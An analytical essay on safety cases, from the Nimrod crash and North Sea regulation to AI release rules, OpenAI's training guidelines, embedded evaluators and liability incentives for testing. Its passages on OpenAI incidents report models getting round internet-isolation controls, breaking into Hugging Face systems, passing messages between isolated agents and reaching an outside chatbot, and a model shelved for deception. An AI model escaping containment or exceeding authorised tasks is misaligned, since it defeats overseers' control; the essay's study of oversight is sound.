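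Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. Designers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, and engineering changes in about 1979 and 1989 increased the danger. Somebody should have noticed the danger in the aircraft's safety case, which was finished the year before the crash.

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, investigated for the government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

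BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One, hazard H73, was the risk of fire from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately not disclosed how much remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team then classed H73 as "Tolerable". A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, but nobody heeded the warning.

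The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss of the Nimrod aircraft, but Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. He did find that the paperwork had lulled people into a false sense of security. Anyone who had counted the open hazards in the aircraft's safety case would have known that it was unfinished.

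### How a safety case becomes paperwork

The people who worked on the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This assumption explains much of what went wrong with the safety case. To people who already believe the conclusion, an open hazard looks like unfinished paperwork rather than a possible fire, and the quickest way to finish the paperwork is to relabel the hazard.

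Commercial incentives and poor organisation also weakened safety cases. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) complains of consultants who padded safety cases to justify their invoices and gave customers the answer they wanted. Some had never seen the equipment. The Nimrod's own crews and engineers had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew that it existed. Auditors tended to check compliance with the procedure rather than whether the argument was right. Three organisations were involved in the Nimrod safety case, and each could take another's signature as a sign that somebody had checked the work.

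Cullen had heard similar criticism in his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave also recommends a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a flaw to avoid the cost of redesign. This trap is most dangerous when work on the safety case starts late. An AI developer that has already trained its model would be in that position, since redesign might mean paying to train it again.

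Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also adopted York's advice that safety-case writers should argue that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe, and list where they are not.

### Leveson's objections and the replies

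In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to asking engineers to argue that a system is safe, because this invites confirmation bias. She also criticised assurance that begins after the design is complete. Her most controversial claim was that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

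Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated North Sea platforms for HSE and helped develop its safety-case system, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He points out that she gave no source for the accident rates and that the published North Sea data don't support her claims. He thinks she relied too heavily on the Nimrod example. He accepts her point about confirmation bias, but says this is why Britain and Australia have a regulator challenge every offshore safety case. Leveson had compared safety cases with the US Navy's approach to nuclear submarines. Wilkinson answers that detailed rules suit a single organisation with a few classes of submarine, whereas oil platforms differ from one another and belong to many companies. Frontier models are closer to the platforms in this respect.

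Wilkinson has the better argument about accident rates, though he concedes that it is hard to prove that safety cases prevented a disaster. Safety cases are harder to defend against the charge of confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) replies to Leveson that good authors also examine why a system may be unsafe. They should, but Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias, so much of the work of catching it falls to reviewers.

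The objection that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development applies more to AI than to oil. Habli and his co-authors dismiss it, but Habli is also one of the York authors who complain that AI researchers do this.

Leveson's most important point for AI may be one she made in *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers. She worried that regulators were setting goals before engineers had the techniques to tell whether a system met them. "Review will not solve the problem when our analysis methods are inadequate," she wrote. A strict regulator can catch a developer who leaves out bad results, but it can't get a reliable answer from a test that doesn't measure the danger. The tests for deception in AI models may have this flaw.

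### Steinzor's case against importing the model

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* reports with disapproval that the presidential commission investigating the disaster recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. Rena Steinzor, a law professor who was then the centre's president, argued that the British system was wrong for the United States.

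One reason was a shortage of staff at the US regulator, which had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities. Steinzor thought that reviewing safety cases would take many times that number and that Congress would not pay for them. Hopkins, who is on the other side of the debate, agrees that regulators need such resources. He says many operators analyse their hazards properly only when a competent and well-funded regulator is checking.

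Steinzor also objected to the secrecy of safety cases. HSE keeps offshore safety cases confidential, whereas the public can read American air and water pollution permits. Steinzor wanted government auditors, campaign groups, insurers and investors to be able to hold companies to account, which they can't do without seeing the documents. The objection also applies to AI, where developers would want to keep parts of a safety case secret for commercial reasons and sometimes for good security reasons.

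She also objected to the amount of risk that Britain accepted. HSE guidance sets the limit for an offshore worker at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. On a platform with 200 workers at that limit, one would die every five years on average. The US Supreme Court had suggested in 1980 that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand risk significant. Steinzor somewhat overstates the contrast, because the British figure is a ceiling, and operators must still make risks below it "as low as reasonably practicable". But HSE also valued a prevented death at £1 million, less than a fifth of the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time.

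BP, the company behind the Gulf well, had long written safety cases in the North Sea. Steinzor asks why, if safety cases create a culture of safety, BP didn't bring one to the Gulf. One possible answer is that companies operate safely where someone makes them, which would be an argument for a strong regulator in both places.

Steinzor proposed requiring the best available safety technology and having the government enforce civil and criminal liability through high-profile lawsuits. She thought liability was a better use of effort than safety cases, whereas Bengio and colleagues want both.

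### What carries over to AI

The clearest advantage in regulating AI is that only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a regulator with 55 specialists could assign several to each company. The reason for giving up purely detailed rules also applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. British officials took nine years to write such rules while the oil industry moved ahead, and AI developers replace their leading models within months.

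AI development also moves too fast to meet another condition, a stable design. An offshore platform stands for decades, so a review every five years is reasonable and a long safety case can be worth the effort. An AI company might spend months on a safety case for a model it is about to replace. It could reuse much of the argument for the next model, but would then have to avoid the Nimrod team's assumption that a system is safe because it has been safe so far.

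Offshore engineers also know what they are guarding against, including how gas escapes and what ignites it. HSE told operators that they would rarely need the precautionary principle, which means acting against a danger before the science is settled, because offshore "the hazards and consequences are well understood". Deception by an AI model is not well understood, nor are the uses that millions of people might find for the model.

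Regulators can also count leaks and see whether they are becoming rarer. AI has no such record, and it isn't obvious which small failures would predict a large one. Unauthorised actions by AI agents, like those in the 2026 incidents, are a plausible candidate, but developers would have to report them using the same definitions for every model.

Expert reviewers are scarce too. HSE has roots in a factory inspectorate founded in 1833, and Wilkinson believes that British and Australian offshore regulators had better pay and standing than their American counterparts. Buhl and colleagues say that both governments and AI developers still need to build the capacity to review safety cases. A government could hire reviewers and make incident reports compulsory within a few years, but understanding how the models fail will depend on research, and legislation can't determine when that research will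 succeed.

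## Who demands evidence of safety before release today?

Neither the European Union nor any American state makes AI developers wait for a regulator to accept a safety case before they release a model, although Britain has such a rule for offshore operators. The EU comes closest, with a code of practice under which developers explain in writing why each model's risks are acceptable. California requires large developers to publish their safety rules and summaries of their risk assessments. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois also requires an independent audit. The strictest rule on paper is one that OpenAI wrote for itself, and it applies to training rather than release.

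| Regime | What must the developer show? | To whom? | When? | Who bears the burden of proof? | Can anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Why the model's risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office | By release, or shortly after in some cases | The developer, when it decides to release; the AI Office, if it wants to intervene | Not in advance, but the AI Office can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
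| California, SB 53 | Its safety framework, and summaries of its risk assessments | The public, and a state office for internal use | At or before release | The state, which must prove a violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | At or before release | The state | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus an audit of its safety practices | The public, the state and an independent auditor | Broadly as in California | The state | No |
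| OpenAI's training guidelines | A safety case for the training run | Senior leaders of the company | Before the run starts or continues | The training team | Any one reviewer can stop the run |

### Europe asks for a written justification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it and reduce the risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer who doesn't sign must show the Commission's AI Office another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

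Signatories write a Model Report for each model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. A Model Report is close to a safety case, although the company that writes it is also the first to judge whether it is convincing.

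OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons when it gives a novice meaningfully more help towards making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. If this baseline moved forward each year, every new model would look only slightly more helpful than existing ones, and none might ever reach the tier.

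OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This practice in effect puts the burden of proof on the company, so the inconclusive 40-person trial in the earlier example would count against the model. The final decision is less strict, because OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence and gives no figure for acceptable risk. For harmful manipulation, one of the four kinds of risk it covers, OpenAI is still working out how to assess models and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

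Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the office's approval to release a model. The Model Report is due by the time of release, and a developer acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim report first. The office will therefore often read the report after people have started using the model. It can still have an online service withdrawn, but it can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

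### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in those assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

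The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. No official has the power to delay a release.

Much of California's SB 53 codifies what large companies already claim to do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But a company that breaks its own framework now also breaks the law. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with both SB 53 and the European code, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If it deployed one anyway, California's attorney general could take it to court.

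This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A state lawyer could prove that a company broke a promise to withhold any model that helps more than 5% of novices finish a laboratory task, but would find it much harder to prove that a "holistic judgment" was wrong. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven co-authors, lists how much detail to require among the choices still open to California. It also defends the state's law, SB 53, against the objection that it came too early. Regulating too soon may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence on which later, stricter rules could be based. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it depends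 on the state being able to check what companies tell it. The career moves of the report's own contributors show how few people can do this work. Since contributing, one author has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

The penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. A company with revenue of $20 billion would face a maximum European fine of $600 million.

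New York came closer to regulating release. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the text close to the law California enacted. The New York act still differs in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours, creating an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them, and setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

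Illinois passed the most demanding of the three, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires this. An auditor can compare what a company did with what it promised, which no outsider can do from published summaries. But an auditor could repeat the failing described at Lord Cullen's rail inquiry by checking only that a company ran every test in its framework, and not whether the tests measure the danger.

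AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus on this approach is emerging and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The laws also allow for action by Congress. Developers can meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

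### OpenAI's case for continuing to train

OpenAI's rules became stricter after an accident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the models wrote files to an internal service for fetching software components, which let agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate leave messages for one another. The models reached the internet through the same service.

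The model mainly involved in the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule about release would never have applied to it. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

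The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September apply to reinforcement learning runs on frontier models. Before a run starts or continues, the team responsible writes a safety case with three technical parts, according to 卜's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

The first covers training the model to behave as intended. Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would let the model earn rewards by cheating, and look for signs that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second covers containment. Attackers working for the company keep trying to break the barriers between the model and the outside world. The third covers monitoring. The training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time.

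A colleague then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in their performance review. The company must have a plan to pause every affected run if somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

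This process is better than the one that produced the Nimrod's safety case, because it begins before the model is finished and makes somebody responsible for disagreeing. But having several vetoes adds less protection than it seems to, because reviewers who rely on the same tests will all miss what those tests miss, and they all work for a company that wants the run to continue. OpenAI says it is still putting the guidelines into practice.

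An incident on 20 September, eight days before the guidelines came out, suggests which parts of them matter most. An agent in training used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for two and a half hours. A pause triggered by unanswered alerts would not have helped, because someone had answered this one. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two further barriers.

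### From training to staff to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes stricter controls. Training now runs without internet access and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is the more useful change because most of the delay in September came before anyone decided to stop.

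An OpenAI model has to pass one safety review before staff can use it and another before its public release. Once in internal use, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real programming work. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have.

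Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and reviews the alerts from internal use again. It also gives its most capable models to outside testers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Internal use gives OpenAI a record of small failures in real work, much like the offshore regulator's count of leaks, but only the company can see the full record.

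These standards have stopped at least one release. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to hold it back. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The episode shows that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks, but not what it would do if a problem took a year to fix.

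In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its protections fell behind its models. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on published risk reports, due every three to six months. A report like the one on Mythos Preview can contain most of a safety case. But a periodic report on the company's models differs from a condition that each model must meet, and Anthropic decides how to respond if the conclusion is unfavorable.

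Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly calls for safety cases. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, a governance body inside the company must find its safety case adequate before general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal deployment. A model below every level needs no safety case, so whether one is required depends on the tests used to determine if the model has reached a level.

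### Outsiders with a desk inside the company

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators into their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Unlike those examiners, METR has no legal authority and relies on an agreement with the company. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them.

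OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced similar but narrower arrangements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the largest. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. A safety case using a trustworthiness argument would need good answers to all four questions.

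METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests missed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work.

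The terms of publication matter as much as the access. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

Another rule limits what Apollo could publish from conversations with employees. If an engineer told Apollo, for example, that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from computer logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over undocumented facts that staff know,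 which are often the most useful thing an inspector learns.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but by November it had accepted less. That decision is easier to defend because Apollo can describe the limits publicly, so readers can see which parts of the company it didn't examine.

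Internal checks also depend on staff who feel free to object. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired the week before, write to the company's oversight bodies. Jasmine Wang had co-led its safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three fear that the dismissals, and the way the company talked about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work closely with outsiders. This is only their side of the dispute, but if staff are afraid to speak openly, the written dissent is at risk, because the employee who writes it has to tell senior colleagues that their argument doesn't hold.

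### Federal proposals to test or block models

Congress has not passed any of the proposed federal rules on release. The oldest proposal still under discussion is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme for advanced models in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they deployed a model without taking part. Models would not have to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release one with alarming results. However, the bill would also require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

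Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department act on test results by asking a judge to block a dangerous model. Its harm thresholds are close to California's definition of catastrophic risk. Going through a court protects the developer from an arbitrary official, but the government would have to quickly assemble a persuasive case about a model that the developer understands far better. If the judge needed proof of danger, the bill would do little about models whose test results are inconclusive.

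In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would cover one kind of internal deployment, which release rules don't address. Amodei opposes a general pause.

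David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was asking for rules that would suit it. The suspicion is reasonable when a company writes the first draft of a bill that would regulate it. One reply is that rules limited to frontier developers put the direct cost on the companies proposing them and exempt small firms. A better test of the charge is who decides what evidence is good enough, because a newcomer with a different method of making models safe could struggle to meet a standard written by established developers.

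OpenAI's proposal is closer to the state laws. Its June 2026 blueprint would put the laws of California, New York and Illinois into a federal statute and stop states from going further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would likewise make the three states' approach national, though Dunne notes that it does more than combine their laws.

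Companies would have a single set of rules, and people in the other 47 states would gain protections they lack today. But no state could try a stricter rule, as Illinois did with audits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks for public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise in steps as confidence in safety improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before moving to the next step. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org, the main reason for acting together is that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

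OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to measure and compare, but two models that predict text equally well can behave very differently once they have tools and further training. The proposal doesn't yet set the first threshold or specify what evidence would pass the check. Developers would also have to agree on who reviews that evidence and who can order a pause.

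## Does the prospect of being sued make a developer test, or avoid finding out?

Whether the threat of a lawsuit leads a developer to test its model depends largely on how courts treat a company that never tested. Testing is usually worth the money if the company must pay for the harm whether or not it tested, but managers may prefer not to know about a danger if victims can win only by proving that the company knew.

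### Reasonable care as a sum

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

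B < P × L

By this formula, a company should spend $1 million, but need not spend $10 million, to remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, because the expected loss is $5 million. *Catastrophic Liability* describes an earlier case, from 1932, in which Hand reasoned similarly. He found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. Likewise, an AI developer couldn't excuse a missing test just by showing that its competitors don't run it.

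*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) treats due care as the level that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company under strict liability chooses that level because it pays for both, and one under negligence chooses it because a company that takes due care owes no damages. So if everyone knows the risk, the two rules should produce the same precautions.

AI developers often don't know how risky a model is and have to pay to find out. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked when liability would lead a company to do so. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise the answer. Under strict liability, a company gathers as much information as is worthwhile for society. Under negligence, this depends on the details of the rule, especially whether the court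 considers only the company's precautions or also its decision to stay uninformed. A related paper by Shavell and Louis Kaplow found that negligence can even make companies gather too much information. A company that learns exactly what care it owes, and takes it, escapes liability, so the knowledge can be worth more to the company than to anyone else.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will cause $2 billion of harm. A perfect test costs $20 million, and safeguards that prevent all the harm cost $50 million. The table shows what the developer expects to pay, in millions of dollars.

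| The developer's choice | Strict liability | Negligence, if only known danger counts | Negligence, if failing to test counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no safeguards | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Safeguards without a test | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Test, then safeguards if needed | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Testing first costs $25 million on average, because the developer always pays for the test and has a 10% chance of also paying for the safeguards. Under strict liability this is the cheapest choice, so the developer tests.

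If the court asks only whether the developer knew that the model was dangerous, the developer's cheapest choice is to do nothing. Without a test, it knows of no danger and owes nothing, while the public bears an expected loss of $200 million. Testing could only add to the developer's costs, because after a bad result it would have to buy the safeguards or face a claim for the full $2 billion. If the court treats the failure to test as careless, the developer's expected cost of doing nothing is again $200 million, so it tests.

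The middle column assumes that nobody can prove the developer knew there was a 10% chance of danger. If a victim could prove this, the Hand formula would already require safeguards, since $50 million is less than $200 million. The developer would then run the test in the hope of avoiding the expense of safeguards. Because ignorance protects the developer only if its suspicions can't be proved, it has a reason not to write them down.

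Strict liability doesn't always lead to testing either. With these costs, a developer that put the chance of danger above 60% would install the safeguards without testing. One that put it below about 1% would do neither. This is worrying because the developer acts on its own estimate, which may be too low. If the true chance is 10% but the developer believes it is 0.5%, it expects to lose only $10 million and won't spend $20 million on a test. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, compare this to the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic bidder wins an auction and overpays. The companies keenest to release models may be those that judge their own models safest, even if that judgment is irrational.

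Real tests also miss some dangerous models. If the test missed more than about 13% of them, the developer would do better to skip it and install safeguards on every model. The public would be safe, because the safeguards in this example always work, but the developer would have produced no evidence for a safety case. Liability gives a company a reason to pay for information that might change its own decision, but convincing a regulator may take much more information than that.

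Bajtelsmit and Thistle conclude that when insurance is available, tort law may not give companies enough reason to test. They point out that a test is a gamble for a cautious company, since it may reveal much higher costs than the company expected. A company that doesn't test can insure against the possibility of those higher costs as well as against the accident itself. They also find that insurers restore some of the incentive to test if they raise premiums after a claim.

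### When victims need the company's own research

In the strict liability column, the developer pays whenever its model causes harm, but in practice victims must first prove that the model caused it. Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that Shavell overlooked this problem by assuming that victims could get their evidence from somewhere other than the manufacturer.

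Wagner was writing about chemicals that may cause cancer or other illnesses decades after exposure. A sick person who sues the manufacturer must produce research showing that the chemical can cause the illness, and often nobody has done that research. The manufacturer is best placed to do it, since it knows what is in the product and can still change the design. But a bad finding would give victims the proof they lack. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance", combined with a "penalty for knowledge".

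The penalty remains even for companies that test carefully. Some American courts accept the defence that a manufacturer did all the testing that science allowed at the time, but others don't, and victims usually choose where to sue. If a judge or jury decides that the tests fell slightly short, the company loses the defence and its own results become evidence against it.

In the worked example, testing costs the developer $25 million on average, and not testing costs $200 million only if victims always prove their case. If they could prove it less than one time in eight, not testing would be cheaper, even under strict liability.

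Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found that basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals. These findings fit Wagner's theory but don't prove it, because companies also had little commercial reason to test and regulators seldom required them to. Wagner holds the courts only partly responsible and notes that nobody had measured the effect of liability rules on this kind of testing. A later article, Wagner (2004), makes a similar complaint about environmental regulation, under which a company that reports a possible harm may face further rules.

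Wagner limits the argument to harms that appear late and have many possible causes, so it applies to some AI harms better than others. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, investigators may learn from the logs within days which model did it. But van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses a model's advice to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A biological attack could be just as hard to trace, since investigators would have to find out who made the weapon and whether a model had made a real difference. The developer's own tests might be the best evidence of whether it had.

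### Liability for not having tested

Two law professors proposed in 1997 to make companies pay for not knowing whether their products were dangerous. Margaret Berger, in *Eliminating General Causation*, wanted companies to be liable for failing to develop safety data and share it with the public. As Pierce explains in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, a victim would have to show exposure to the substance, an injury of a kind that it might cause, and a failure to test or warn adequately. The company could escape liability only by proving that its product hadn't caused the injury, which is usually as hard as proving that it had. Berger would also have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable, to give them a reason to find out about the risks of their company's products.

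Under Wagner's plan, a manufacturer's liability depends on how much it has tested its product. If it hasn't done even minimal testing, which might mean one or two short laboratory studies, the court presumes that the product caused the harm, and the company must prove otherwise. If it has done the minimum, the victim must prove causation as before. If it has tested comprehensively and found the product safe, nobody can sue it. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

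Wagner accepts that a company whose minimal tests gave a worrying result would have little legal reason to investigate further, because victims would still struggle to prove their case. For example, an AI developer might run one required set of hacking puzzles, see that its model scored high, and test no further.

Pierce agrees that liability rules discourage testing and praises Wagner's account of how they do so. But he thinks both remedies would be worse than the problem, because courts can't judge whether a company has tested enough. His example is a man with cancer who has drunk orange juice and coffee every morning for ten years. Both drinks contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals. Pierce argues that under either proposal the sellers would have to show that they had tested their drinks adequately. The cheapest useful laboratory test cost less than $10,000, the tests required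 under the main US chemicals law cost $300,000 to $700,000, and those for a new drug cost about $231 million. Whatever the seller had spent, a jury that saw the man dying could easily decide that it should have paid for another test.

A court would face the same difficulty with AI, and perhaps a worse one, since researchers still disagree about whether the available tests measure the danger at all. Setting the minimum required tests in advance would reduce the problem, and Wagner wanted a panel of scientists to do this. Her plan would punish a company for leaving out a named test, and a judge can check whether the company ran it.

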